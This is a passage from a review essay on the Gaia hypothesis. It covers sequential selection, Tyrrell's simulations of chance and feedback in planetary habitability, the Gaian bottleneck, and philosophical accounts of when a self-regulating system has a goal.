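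To show that a single system can find something very improbable in this way, Arthur adapts an example that Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Karen Neander used. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each with the 26 letters of the alphabet, and the goal is the phrase METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL, from *Hamlet*. Dawkins bred many copies of a sequence, but Arthur uses one lock and spins its wheels once a second.

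If all the wheels spin every time, each try has one chance in 26²³, or about 3.5 × 10³², of producing the phrase. The search would take about 10²⁵ years on average, roughly a quadrillion times the age of the universe. The search is far shorter if the lock keeps any correct letter and spins only the others. In the slowest version, the letters have to fall into place from left to right. Each takes 26 seconds on average, so all 23 take 598 seconds, or about ten minutes. If the letters can fall into place in any order, Arthur's formula gives about a minute and a half.

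The slow version represents cases in which each step is possible only after the one before. Arthur compares it to a word puzzle in which a player turns HEAD into TAIL by changing one letter at a time, and every step has to be a real word, such as HEAL or TEAL. For a biosphere, the planet would have to be habitable at each step. Some of these puzzles have no solution, and there may likewise be no route to a well-regulated planet.

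Memory doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that each correct wheel has a small chance *ν* of spinning again every second. A wrong wheel becomes correct with a chance of 1/26, and a correct one becomes wrong with a chance of *ν* × 25/26. In the long run, each wheel is therefore correct for a share of the time equal to

1 / (1 + 25*ν*)

For all 23 wheels to be correct together reasonably often, Arthur requires this share to be at least 1 − 1/23. *ν* must then be below 1/(25 × 22), or one in 550, which he calls the error threshold. At the threshold, the lock shows the whole phrase about a third of the time. If correct letters slip one time in 55, it shows the phrase for about one second in every 5,500. If they slip one time in ten, the phrase appears about once in 100,000 years. At these higher rates, the search still favours correct letters but loses them too quickly to assemble the whole phrase.

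Sequential selection is cumulative only if something, such as species or nutrient cycles, carries over from one collapse to the next. Otherwise each recovery starts over. Arthur therefore says that the process Lenton and colleagues describe, read strictly, is not cumulative, though he suspects that they intended the cumulative version.

The lock model makes the simplifying assumption that correct letters stay in place. On a planet, a feature that helps to steady the climate has to last longer because of that help. If a feedback does nothing until all its parts are in place, the individual parts add no stability, and this process does not favor keeping them. The model therefore shows that cumulative selection could work quickly in a population of one, provided that partial improvements also make the system more durable. It does not show whether they do so on Earth.

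### Why Arthur rejects a lucky Gaia

Arthur also uses the lock to argue against "lucky Gaia", an idea that Andrew Watson, who designed Daisyworld with Lovelock, has discussed. On this view, there are so many planets that a few might stay habitable by chance, and people could only find themselves on one of those. Arthur thinks the idea is "unviable", even though he notes that the Milky Way has roughly a trillion stars and that astronomers have evidence for at least one planet around each.

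Arthur's reason is that adding more guessers helps random guessing very little. If a trillion locks were each set at random once, they could be expected to match a target of only about eight letters, because 26⁸ is about 200 billion and 26⁹ is more than five trillion. Even if each lock were reset every second, matching all 23 letters would take about ten trillion years. Arthur regards Gaia, a system of interconnected chemical cycles, as complex in the same sense, so he concludes that it needs a mechanism.

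This argument depends heavily on how improbable regulation is, which nobody knows. If regulating a climate by chance is as unlikely as guessing 12 letters, the odds are about 95,000 to one against finding even one planet in the galaxy that does it. If it is as unlikely as guessing five letters, the galaxy should have about 84,000 planets that regulate their climate.

The lock also has only one correct phrase. Dyke and Weaver's random organisms could settle at any of several stable points, and each additional stable state improves the odds of reaching one. Arthur accepts that there may be many Gaian states, or that planets may tend to drift towards them. Either would weaken the comparison.

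His argument also assumes that chance must assemble the whole system at once. But recycling can evolve through ordinary natural selection, as the flask model showed, and only the combined effect of the resulting cycles on the climate might be a matter of luck. His calculation therefore refutes the idea that a complex system of regulation could appear all at once on some lucky planet. It is a weaker objection to the idea that evolution built the parts and the Earth was lucky in their combined effect.

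### One change described at three levels

Arthur does without a population of biospheres. Bourrat tries to find a population inside the biosphere, using the Price equation, a formula that the geneticist George Price devised in 1970 to divide any change in a population into two parts. The equation has the form

change in average *Z* = *H*² × *β* × Var(*Z*) + average change within individuals

The term before the plus sign is selection, the product of Lewontin's three conditions described earlier. Bourrat calls the rest transmission bias. It covers changes between parents and offspring or, if nothing reproduces, changes in an individual as it persists. Var(*Z*) is zero for a single biosphere, so the selection term is zero and any change in the Earth's biosphere counts as transmission bias.

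But the biosphere has parts, and the equation applies to them too. Bourrat imagines a planet whose albedo, the share of sunlight that it reflects, rises from 0 to 1 in four equal steps. He divides the planet into four ecosystems of equal size, and divides these into individual organisms. In the first step, one dark ecosystem turns white. In the second, the white ecosystem doubles in size and replaces one of the three dark ones, so half the planet is now white. The equation classifies the four steps differently depending on which units it describes:

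| Change in albedo | The planet as one unit | Ecosystems | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | transmission | transmission | transmission |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | transmission | selection | selection |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | transmission | transmission | transmission |
| 0.75 to 1 | transmission | transmission | selection |

All three columns describe the same events, and Bourrat argues that no fact makes one of them the correct description. He concludes that a trait of the whole planet can be an adaptation, meaning a product of natural selection, even though no selection acted on planets. The equation doesn't guarantee that such a trait is an adaptation. If selection explained none of the steps at any level, the claim that Gaia had adaptations would be false. Selection might also favour white organisms in one ecosystem and dark ones in another, so that the effects cancel out over the whole planet.

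This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Gaia and natural selection are incompatible in principle, but it doesn't show that natural selection favours regulation. In the example, the planet becomes whiter because white ecosystems grow at the expense of dark ones, and the equation would also hold if the planet froze as a result. Hermida and Okasha would presumably treat the change as a by-product, like the disappearance of the red squirrels.

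Bourrat admits that the equation can't explain why Gaia lasts or how it survives free riders, which benefit without contributing, so he uses other arguments for both. A free rider could ruin the whole system only if it were adaptable enough to invade every habitat before the first ones collapsed. Hamilton thought humans were the only such "Genghis Khan" species. Quick, local damage mainly harms the places where it began, and neighbours can then move in.

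Bourrat recognises that this doesn't work for damage that is global or long delayed. For those cases he relies on sequential selection, preferably with memory. He also assumes that combining stable parts produces a more stable whole, which he says would need testing.

### Whether one history can show selection

Hermida and Okasha accept that sequential selection is a coherent idea but deny that it is Darwinian. They rely on Lewontin's distinction between variational explanations, of why a group has these members and not others, and transformational explanations, of how an individual changed. For example, if every child in a school class is musical, an entrance exam would be a variational explanation and early training a transformational one. They argue that Darwin's theory is variational and sequential selection is not.

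A population of one can still have a variational explanation. When only one dodo was left, natural selection still explained why the dodo population consisted of a flightless bird rather than a different bird that could fly. Sequential selection explains why this biosphere has stabilising feedbacks when it might have lacked them, but not why the Earth has this biosphere rather than a different one. Hermida and Okasha conclude that it is a transformational explanation of a single individual, and so at best an imitation of natural selection.

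Arthur doesn't discuss their paper, but he can accept this conclusion without giving up his theory, because he doesn't claim that Gaia evolves by natural selection. He also argues that the word "selection" implies only that there are several options, since a person can select a dish from a single menu. His category includes the ratio of males to females in a population and the training of neural networks, in which an algorithm makes smaller and smaller changes to a network's settings as its errors shrink. He concedes that the label adds little where a more detailed explanation already exists, as one does for sex ratios and Daisyworld.

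Whether sequential selection counts as selection is therefore a dispute about words. Lenton and colleagues had already said that their mechanisms include both variational and transformational kinds, and Hermida and Okasha say that transformational explanations can be scientifically valuable. Hermida and Okasha's own objection to selection among many planets even supports using one here. They objected that such selection would explain what the survivors are like, but not why the Earth has stayed habitable. That question is about one individual, so a transformational explanation is the right kind of answer.

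Arthur uses "adaptation" for any feature that makes a state last longer, whereas Hermida and Okasha reserve it for features that selection maintains in a population. A stabilising feedback on Earth could be an adaptation on Arthur's definition and have no function on theirs. The choice of definition wouldn't change any prediction about the planet, but it would affect whether biologists could say that the feedback exists to keep the planet habitable.

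Hermida and Okasha also object that the survival of one biosphere can't show whether a useful feature or luck was responsible, as their comparison with a single coin toss illustrated. They note that in ordinary genetics, chance matters most in the smallest populations. They aren't sure that this carries over to a population of one, and they allow that strong enough sequential selection might overcome chance.

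Repeated collapses could help with the problem of having only one biosphere to study, because each recovery is like another toss of a coin. If a coin might be either fair or biased 60 to 40 towards heads, one head raises the odds that it is biased by a factor of 1.2, while ten heads in a row raise them by a factor of about six. However, nobody would be around to record a run that ended in extinction, so it is unclear how much the Earth's run of survivals should count as evidence.

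Lenton and colleagues suggest two ways to get more cases. One is to assemble small communities of microbes many times over and see how often stable recycling emerges. The other is to look at planets around other stars. If life tends to stabilise its planet, inhabited planets should on average be older than they would be if life had no effect or made things worse, though researchers would first have to work out what ages to expect without such a tendency. On Earth, geologists can check claims from the theory with memory, including that important species and cycles survived each collapse and that the states that followed tended to last longer.

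## Does Earth's history show regulation or luck?

Liquid water has existed somewhere on the Earth's surface for three to four billion years. The Earth scientist Toby Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, calls this the "habitability problem", because the Earth could have become uninhabitable in so many ways. The Sun has brightened so much that, if nothing else had changed, a planet that started warm enough for liquid water would be boiling now. An imbalance in carbon can disrupt the climate much faster than the Sun's brightening. Carbon passes through the air, oceans, soils and living things in about 100,000 years. A lasting 25% shortfall in the supply of carbon would freeze the oceans within a few million years, and a similar excess would boil them away within a few tens of millions. Mars seems to have had liquid water once and lost it.

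Life may have kept the Earth's climate stable, rocks and gases may have done so without life, or the climate may have stayed stable by luck. All three could be partly true.

### Feedbacks with and without life

Only some of the planet's feedbacks depend on life. The first four in the table come from a list of processes on the young Earth in Chopra and Lineweaver's *The Case for a Gaian Bottleneck* (2016).

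| Feedback | Effect | Would it work on a dead planet? |
|---|---|---|
| Warming adds water vapour and other greenhouse gases to the air | Amplifies warming | Yes |
| Ice reflects sunlight | Amplifies cooling | Yes |
| Warmth speeds the weathering of silicate rock, which removes carbon dioxide | Steadies temperature | Yes, though life speeds it up |
| Warmth produces low clouds, which reflect sunlight | May steady temperature | Yes |
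| Oxygen reacts with exposed rock | Steadies oxygen | Only if something supplies the oxygen |
| Nitrogen-fixing microbes grow when nitrogen runs short | Steadies the sea's ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus | No |

Rock weathering is the main candidate for a thermostat for Earth's climate. *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026) suggests that processes of this kind, which cycle substances such as water and carbon dioxide between the planet's reservoirs, may be enough to keep a lifeless Earth habitable. The model doesn't rule out that life makes the climate more stable.

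Tyrrell doubts that continental weathering is a dependable thermostat. Field studies suggest that its speed depends heavily on the supply of freshly exposed rock as well as on climate. It also doesn't appear to have slowed as the Earth cooled over the last 66 million years, as it should have if it were a thermostat. Some researchers attribute the recovery from a burst of intense warming about 56 million years ago to the burial of organic carbon rather than to weathering. That would be better evidence for Gaia, since organic carbon comes from living things.

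Oxygen is harder to classify because life supplies it but chemical reactions regulate it. According to Donoghue and colleagues, the air before life contained about one part of oxygen in a trillion. After oxygen rose, reactions with rock may have held it at around a tenth of today's level for over a billion years. Rocks on a lifeless planet would remove oxygen in the same way, but there would be almost none to remove. Whether the oxygen record shows regulation by life depends on how strictly one defines "regulation".

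### When life made things worse

Life has also destabilised the planet. When oxygen rose, between about 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, it reduced methane, a greenhouse gas that microbes had been producing. Donoghue and colleagues think the loss of methane could have cooled the climate enough to contribute to the glaciations of that time, when ice reached low latitudes. Something similar may have happened at the end of the Proterozoic, which ended about 540 million years ago. Tyrrell says the spread of the first forests triggered another severe glaciation.

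The worst of these episodes, which geologists call Snowball Earth, may have come close to ending all life. Photosynthetic algae survived the later ones, so some of the surface must have stayed habitable. The ice may have melted because frozen rock takes up little carbon dioxide while volcanoes go on releasing it, so the gas could build up and warm the planet. If so, a geological process that would also work on a dead planet ended a crisis that life had helped to cause.

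Donoghue and colleagues see a pattern of long stable intervals separated by short transitions, which they regard as characteristic of self-regulating systems. The pattern fits sequential selection, but it doesn't show that the stable states were good for life in general. They describe a model by Horne and colleagues in which the earlier oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved, the longer the air stayed without oxygen. Photosynthesis needs phosphorus, which comes from the weathering of continental rock. In an ocean with patches of oxygen, phosphorus ended up in organic sediments, which couldn't weather by oxidation until the air contained oxygen. The phosphorus shortage limited growth and therefore oxygen production. This feedback depends on life and stabilises the atmosphere, but it favoured microbes that oxygen poisons and delayed the rise of organisms that breathe it.

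### Tyrrell's case against Gaia

In *On Gaia* (2013), Tyrrell weighed the hypothesis against this kind of evidence and rejected it. Boyle summarises his argument in six points. Gaia's defenders answer some of them directly and others only partly.

1. The chemical disequilibrium of the air requires only that life affects the air, not that it regulates anything. Defenders can grant this and rest their case on feedbacks. Lenton, for example, appeals to stabilising mechanisms for oxygen, temperature, ocean nutrients and carbon dioxide.
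2. The sea's ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus stays close to the ratio in plankton because of what limits the growth of different microbes, which is nothing like an organism regulating its body. Lenton replies that Gaia needn't resemble an organism. The stability is real and needs explaining in either case.
3. Evolutionary innovations have been at least as likely to harm life's prospects as to improve them. Lenton's answer concerns the long run. Over the whole of its history, he argues, the biosphere has captured more energy, recycled elements more intensively and gained stabilising mechanisms.
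4. Metabolic rates, total biomass and the number of species follow temperature, with little sign of influence in the other direction. Defenders can cite the glaciations that life helped to trigger, which show that it does influence temperature. They are poor examples of regulation, though.
5. A slightly warmer Earth with more carbon dioxide would probably be more productive, so life isn't holding either at its best value. This counts only against the optimising version of Gaia, which Lovelock had dropped by 1989.
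6. Global glaciations show that temperature has not stayed within a habitable range, and luck was decisive in life's survival. Defenders answer that imperfect regulation is still regulation, and that it has improved over time.

The points about harmful innovations and glaciations are the ones that challenge the version of Gaia still in dispute. Boyle notices a weakness in the replies to them. If growing diversity and productivity count as evidence for Gaia, past extinctions and a climate too cold for the greatest productivity should count against it, and nobody has said how to weigh the evidence on each side.

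### A hundred thousand random planets

Tyrrell's 2020 study tried to separate luck from mechanism by simulation. Each planet in it has one variable, its surface temperature *T*, which changes according to

rate of change of *T* = *f*(*T*) + *φt*

Here *f*(*T*) is the combined warming or cooling from all the planet's feedbacks at that temperature, *t* is time, and *φ* is a slow trend such as a brightening star. Tyrrell generated a random *f* for each planet by placing between 2 and 20 points evenly across his habitable range of −10 to 60°C, giving each point a random rate of warming or cooling, and joining them with straight lines. As a result, some planets had temperatures they returned to after a disturbance, and others had zones of runaway heating or cooling.

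Tyrrell generated 100,000 simulated planets and ran each 100 times, keeping its feedbacks the same but randomly varying its starting temperature and shocks. Each run lasted three billion years, roughly the time intelligent life took to evolve on Earth, and failed as soon as the temperature left the habitable range. The shocks represented events such as eruptions and asteroid impacts. Each run had on average about 12,000 small shocks of around 2°C, 220 medium ones of around 8°C and two or three large ones of around 32°C, at random times.

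Only 1.45% of the ten million runs succeeded. That overall rate fixes what the results would have looked like if chance alone had mattered, or if a planet's feedbacks had settled its fate in advance:

| | Chance alone | Feedbacks alone | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets that stayed habitable at least once | about 77,000 | about 1,450 | 8,710 |
| Planets that stayed habitable on all 100 runs | 0 | about 1,450 | 1 |
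| Chance that a planet that succeeded once would do so again | 1.45% | 100% | 39% |

Most planets that succeeded at least once did not do so reliably. According to the University of Southampton (2020), about 8,000 of them succeeded fewer than 50 times in 100, including about 4,500 that succeeded fewer than 10 times. Tyrrell concludes that the Earth's long habitability was probably contingent, and that different eruptions or impacts could have ended it.

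The conclusion that both chance and feedbacks matter seems solid, because it held in all 37 variants of the model that Tyrrell tried. The 39% figure is a much less reliable guide to the Earth, because success rates differed greatly between variants and nobody knows how feedbacks are distributed on real planets. Tyrrell's standard model also has no overall bias towards stabilising feedbacks, whereas Gaia's defenders claim that life supplies one. Since *f*(*T*) doesn't distinguish living processes from lifeless ones, the simulation tests the roles of luck and feedbacks but leaves open whether life contributes to those feedbacks.

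### What survival can prove

Anyone who asks why their planet stayed habitable must live on one that did. This is called the anthropic principle, or observer selection. Tyrrell remarks in *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable* that Earth scientists almost never mention it.

Survival is still some evidence of regulation, even allowing for observer selection, because planets that last tend to have better feedbacks than planets that don't. But, as with the million imaginary planets earlier, the strength of that evidence depends on how common good feedbacks were to begin with, which is what the argument over Gaia is about.

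Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in one galaxy life stabilises nine inhabited planets in ten, while in another only one in a million stays habitable, by luck. If life begins on billions of planets in each, both galaxies will contain observers whose planets have been habitable for billions of years, so we can't infer from the Earth's survival which galaxy we live in. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) describes the same difficulty with the origin of life, which happened early on Earth. Spiegel and Turner showed that this one case is compatible with life being either almost certain or astronomically unlikely to arise on planets like Earth.

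Boyle compares asking why the Earth stayed habitable to asking why one always sees roads when one goes driving. He thinks the more interesting question is how the Earth differs from a version of itself that became uninhabitable, which the comparison doesn't address. Observer selection, the fact that we could only find ourselves on a planet that stayed habitable, is compatible with any answer to that question, including effective regulation.

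The climate record is more informative than the fact that life survived. Observers could only exist on a planet that stayed habitable, but its climate need not have stayed far from the limits of habitability. A climate much steadier than survival required would therefore be evidence of regulation, while a series of narrow escapes would suggest luck. Earth's record has some of each, with long stable intervals and at least two periods of near-global ice.

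### The Gaian bottleneck

Chopra and Lineweaver's Gaian bottleneck hypothesis combines regulation and luck. They argue that the ingredients of life are common and that life may begin on many wet, rocky planets, but that most of it dies out within about a billion years. In their account, impacts on a young planet repeatedly heat its surface and add or remove water. As the impacts become rarer, the planet passes through a short habitable period and then drifts towards a runaway greenhouse or a permanent freeze. Life lasts only if it happens to evolve ways to regulate greenhouse gases and the planet's reflectivity during that period. Chopra and Lineweaver infer that planets have to be inhabited to remain habitable.

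The bottleneck argument requires the lifeless thermostat to fail on young planets. Chopra and Lineweaver point out that silicate weathering needs rock exposed to the air, and that dry continents may have covered only 2–3% of the Earth as late as 2.5 billion years ago. However, Tyrrell notes newer proposals that place the thermostat on islands or on the sea floor, where a lack of continents would matter much less. The 2026 model of an Earth without life also counts against the argument, since it suggests that an uninhabited planet can stay habitable.

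The hypothesis also needs an explanation of why life would steady a climate. Lineweaver and Chopra (2025), in *Other Earths, Gaian bottlenecks and Darwinized Gaias*, suggest that early microbes could have influenced temperature by producing and consuming methane. Borrowing Doolittle's argument about clades, they count abilities that evolved by selection on a smaller scale as global adaptations if those abilities then helped life as a whole to persist. They conclude that "Darwinized Gaias may be rare but they are plausible".

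Donoghue and colleagues object that describing how microbes could alter the climate doesn't explain why their net effect would be stabilising. The bottleneck hypothesis doesn't require a stabilising effect in general, if life arises on enough planets and happens to stabilise the climate on a few. But then life has no general tendency to regulate its planet, and the Earth's regulation is itself luck.

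### ExoGaia

*Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres* (Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) uses a simulation called ExoGaia to look for bottlenecks. Its planets have up to eight atmospheric chemicals, each of which either traps heat or reflects sunlight. Randomly chosen non-biological reactions turn some chemicals into others. Microbes eat one chemical and excrete another, and mutations can change which ones. All microbes prefer the same temperature and share the same air, so none can gain an advantage over the others by improving the climate.

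Most of the simulated planets would have become far too hot without life. Nicholson and colleagues introduced a single microbe species as each planet warmed through the species' preferred temperature, then followed the planet for 500,000 time steps. The microbes ate atmospheric gases that on average trapped heat, so the planet cooled. Below the preferred temperature this produced a negative feedback, because cooling slowed the microbes' growth, gases built up again and the planet warmed. Above it the feedback was positive, because warming killed microbes and let more gas accumulate, and the planet usually overheated until all the microbes were dead.

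They generated 100 planets at each of nine levels of connectivity, the chance that a lifeless reaction links any two chemicals, and ran each planet 100 times. Some of their results were:

| Connectivity | Planets where life never took hold | Planets where life always lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 77 |

The planets in between were of two kinds. On "critical" planets, life often took hold but died out at unpredictable times. On "bottleneck" planets, it either died early or lasted to the end, depending on whether microbes evolved in time to eat a chemical that was building up. So a bottleneck is only one of several possible histories.

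Life lasted best on simulated planets where lifeless reactions already recycled most of the chemicals, because microbes that controlled one chemical then influenced many others. Life and geology together kept these planets habitable. Of the 900 planets, 44 would have had a suitable temperature without life, but only one of those reliably kept its inhabitants. Microbes cooled these planets by consuming gases from the atmosphere, even though no cooling was needed. The same behaviour would have kept a hotter planet habitable, so whether organisms help or harm their planet can depend on how its conditions would have changed without them.

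Nicholson and colleagues deliberately left lifeless temperature feedbacks out of ExoGaia, so the model shows what life could do without any other thermostat. They also left out a brightening star and outside shocks, the features that made Tyrrell's planets so unreliable. They say the proportions of each kind of planet in the model can't be carried over to real planets. They think the Earth could be either a lucky bottleneck planet or one of the type where life always lasts.

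### What other planets could show

Earth's history alone can't distinguish regulation from luck, but more cases would help. The competing views make different predictions about rocky planets several billion years old that orbit at a suitable distance from their stars. Tyrrell states his prediction, as do Chopra and Lineweaver. The predictions in the other two rows follow from the views.

| View | Most such planets | Those that still have liquid water |
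|---|---|---|
| Life usually stabilises its planet | Habitable, wherever life has begun | Mostly inhabited, with air far from equilibrium |
| Gaian bottleneck | Too hot or frozen, with air at equilibrium | Inhabited, with air far from equilibrium |
| Rocks and gases are enough | Habitable, with or without life | Many lifeless, with air near equilibrium |
| Random feedbacks and chance | Uninhabitable | Either |

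A galaxy full of dead planets would fit both Tyrrell's view and the bottleneck, so it would do little to decide between them. Finding several old planets with liquid water and air near chemical equilibrium would be strong evidence that a planet doesn't need life to stay habitable. If nearly every old, wet planet had air far from equilibrium, Gaia's defenders would have the best evidence they could hope for. The ages of inhabited planets would also help. The bottleneck implies that nearly all losses come early and the survivors then last, but if chance disasters do most of the damage, biospheres should keep dying at every age.

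Such a survey is some way off. Astronomers can most easily study the atmospheres of large gas planets around small, faint stars, and are only beginning to try with Earth-sized planets. Donoghue and colleagues also warn that life has to be very productive to push an atmosphere detectably out of equilibrium, so a planet could have life that its air doesn't reveal. Oxygen can also be a false sign of life, because a planet that loses its water in a runaway greenhouse can build up oxygen without any life.

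Chopra and Lineweaver suggest a nearer test, looking in Martian and Venusian rocks 3.8 to 4.3 billion years old for the unusual carbon isotope ratios that living things leave behind. Traces of life that began independently of Earth's and soon died out would support the bottleneck hypothesis, while independent life that still survives would count against it.

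## When does a self-regulating system have a goal?

A planet could keep itself habitable without having habitability as a goal. Few people would say that a lifeless planet whose rocks kept its temperature stable was trying to stay warm, but most would say that a thermostat has a goal, or at least serves one. Philosophers and biologists have proposed several accounts of this difference. Some are based only on what a system does and others on where its behaviour comes from, so they can give opposite answers for the same system.

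A goal isn't quite the same as a function, because a trait can have a function, but only an activity, or the thing that carries it out, can have a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Even when a behaviour has both, its goal can differ from its function. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink every day in response to light. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter with lamps could confirm. Okasha thinks that selection probably favoured the movement for something correlated with the light level, such as avoiding predators. So even if the Earth's stabilising feedbacks have no function, the Earth might still have goals.

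### Judging by behaviour

Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and the philosopher Ernest Nagel in the 1970s looked for signs of a goal in a system's behaviour. One sign is that the system returns to its course after a disturbance. Nagel called this "persistence", a word that usually means lasting in the debate over Gaia. The other is plasticity, the ability to reach the same end state from many different starting points. A homing torpedo shows both, because it turns back towards its target after a current pushes it sideways and can find the target from many launch points. Nagel's own example was the human body, which keeps the water content of its blood at about 90%.

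The hardest case for this account is a marble in a bowl. Wherever it starts, it ends up at the bottom, and it rolls back there if someone nudges it. A cup of tea in a room at 20°C raises the same problem. Its temperature *T* roughly follows the rule

rate of change of *T* = −*k* × (*T* − 20)

where *k* is a positive number that depends on the cup. The tea ends up at 20°C whether it starts hot or iced, and it returns there if someone reheats it. Now take a well-insulated room with a machine that heats or cools in proportion to the gap between the room's temperature and 20°C. It follows the same rule, so a record of temperatures could not show which of the two has a goal.

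Nagel therefore added a condition that Okasha calls "somewhat obscure". According to *Teleology and function in non-living nature* (Babcock 2023), Nagel required a goal-directed system to have internal mechanisms that are partly independent of one another, as the jets of a torpedo are. In the room, someone could cut the wire between the sensor and the machine, and the temperature gap would remain uncorrected. In the tea, the gap itself drives the heat out, so there is no such wire to cut. This condition separates the two cases, but a torpedo obeys the laws of physics as strictly as a cup of tea does, and it is unclear how much independence a system needs.

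One could also ask what a system would do if its usual route were blocked. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* describes a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if it had run straight on, the cheetah would have followed. The cheetah does whatever catching the gazelle requires. By contrast, if someone built a ridge across the bowl, the marble would stop behind it.

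Okasha also objects that a system's behaviour rarely shows which of its effects is the goal. In Daisyworld, for example, while both colours of daisy survive, a brightening star gradually lowers the planet's average temperature by a few degrees, but the total area of daisies and the temperature of each colour's patches don't change. If the goal is whatever the system holds most constant, then Daisyworld's goal is a fixed area of daisies, and its mild climate is a side effect. But the planet's behaviour is also consistent with the mild climate being the goal.

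### A signal or an instruction

Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed in 1943 that goal-directed behaviour works through negative feedback. On their account, a system has a goal if information about its distance from some state makes it move towards that state. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, name thermostats and homing torpedoes as the model cases. The account improved on merely describing behaviour by explaining how a machine could pursue an end without the future causing the present.

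However, feedback is very common. Rocks would regulate the temperature of a lifeless planet through negative feedback, so on this account a dead planet would have a goal. Some goals also seem to exist without any feedback from them. A salmon swims back to the stream where it hatched, and Okasha asks what happens if the stream has dried up. The fish is still heading for its home stream, but there is no longer a stream to send it a signal or be the end state it reaches. He concludes that feedback alone cannot define having a goal.

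The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought that feedback only makes goal-directed behaviour more precise, and that the goal itself lies in a program in the animal's DNA, produced by evolution. On this view, the salmon has its goal whether or not the stream exists. Okasha doubts that genomes work like programs, since the activity of genes often depends on conditions around them. He prefers to say that a goal-directed system has an inner state that represents its goal and helps to cause its behaviour. The system can then compare the goal with its present state and act to reduce the difference.

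A thermostat's setting arguably represents its goal. Watson and Lovelock observed that Daisyworld has nothing like this setting. Its daisies all grow best at the same temperature, but nothing on the planet compares the climate with that temperature. Inner representation is a demanding test, though, and Okasha isn't sure that even a tadpole's growth into a frog meets it, although biologists have long treated that growth as a clear example of a goal-directed process.

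### Guidance from outside

Field theory puts the source of guidance outside the thing that has the goal. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, define a field broadly as a larger physical structure that surrounds a thing and consistently affects it. The Earth's magnetic field guides sea turtles back to the beach where they hatched, and chemicals spreading from food guide a swimming bacterium. If something pushes the bacterium off course, the chemical gradient is still there to redirect it, which explains why it returns after a disturbance. The bacterium can also enter the gradient at any point, which explains plasticity. A thing's internal mechanisms matter but can't supply the direction.

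Their best example is the dung beetle, which rolls a ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles won't steal it. When researchers fitted some beetles with tiny shields that hid the night sky, those beetles lost their way, while beetles that could see the Milky Way rolled straight. A beetle's nervous system moves its legs, but on its own it cannot detect which direction the beetle is facing.

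The field can also lie inside an organism, as long as it is outside the part that it guides. In the biologist Michael Levin's experiments with flatworms, researchers cut off a worm's head and tail and then changed the electrical state of the rest of its body, and it grew a head at each end. When they cut off its ends again, it grew two heads again, although its genes had not changed. Babcock and McShea infer that an electrical field across the body guides the cells as they build its shape.

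In the earlier paper *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) trace the opposite view to Aristotle, who thought that a hammer gets its purpose from its maker, while an oak tree grows towards its adult form because of an inner nature. They argue that the oak also gets its direction from physical fields outside itself or its parts, and that nobody has to intend the result.

This definition is broad enough to include the marble again. Gravity and the sides of the bowl surround the marble and guide it to the bottom, so Babcock and McShea count it as minimally goal-directed. Babcock goes further and accepts goals throughout lifeless nature, including a slight one in a falling rock. He points out that before Newton, a rock's tendency to fall looked like a purpose, and Aristotle explained it as part of the rock's nature. Babcock thinks people stopped calling the fall goal-directed only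 because physics had explained it. He argues that if someone discovered a law that predicted almost perfectly how microbes seek food, microbes would seem more mechanical but would behave just as they do now, so it would be odd to conclude that they had never had goals.

This is a good argument against treating a simple explanation as proof that there is no goal. It doesn't show that falling rocks have goals, because someone could reply that microbes do something rocks don't. Babcock answers that the difference is one of degree. As a rule of thumb, he says, a thing is more goal-directed the more it can stray from its course and still come back. A rock can hardly stray at all, a marble can stray a little, and a torpedo or an animal much more.

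The rule gives some strange rankings. A marble in a kilometre-wide bowl could stray a very long way, which would make it more goal-directed than the same marble in a teacup. It might even outrank a bacterium, which loses its way when it leaves the food gradient. Babcock also links the degree of goal-directedness to the system's complexity, which would keep both marbles near the bottom of the scale. But the two measures can rank systems differently.

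### Terminal and targeted processes

García-Valdecasas (2025) argues in *Living systems are targeted* that marbles and microbes differ in kind. He objects that field theory counts too many physical processes as goal-directed because it leaves out the direction in which they run. He calls a process "terminal" if it simply follows the general tendency of energy to spread out and order to decay, as when friction turns a marble's motion into heat until it stops. A "targeted" process uses the same tendency to stay away from that end state. A bacterium, for example, breaks down sugar, which releases heat, and uses some of the energy to repair itself. Total disorder still increases, as the second law of thermodynamics requires, but the bacterium stays organised and out of equilibrium with its surroundings until it dies.

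García-Valdecasas adds that living systems produce some of their own guidance and are directed towards themselves as well as towards things outside them. A food gradient leads a bacterium to sugar, but the gradient matters to the bacterium only because it needs sugar to stay alive. A marble, by contrast, gets no benefit from reaching the bottom of a bowl.

The objection seems right about the marble. It may be harder to apply to hurricanes, which Babcock also counts as goal-directed, because a hurricane keeps its structure by using a flow of heat and stops when the flow does. Staying away from equilibrium is therefore too weak a test to exclude hurricanes, so the objection has to rely on the claim that living systems produce their own guidance. García-Valdecasas suggests that field theory could adopt his distinction. Its defenders could then keep their account of guidance while conceding that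 a marble has a different kind of end.

### A history of selection, or parts that keep one another going

The selected-effects account takes a trait's function to be the effect that selection favoured, as Hermida and Okasha do with the bird of paradise's dance. On this account, bacteria swim towards food *in order to* reach it because ancestors that did so left more descendants. This is an account of functions, but it can support goals if we take the function of a behaviour to be its goal, which is often right, though not in cases like the plankton. A salmon whose stream has gone then still has a goal. Selection favoured swimming home because enough earlier salmon found a stream there, and the loss of the stream doesn't change that history. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, argue against the account, but describe it as the most widely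 accepted theory that explains functions by their history.

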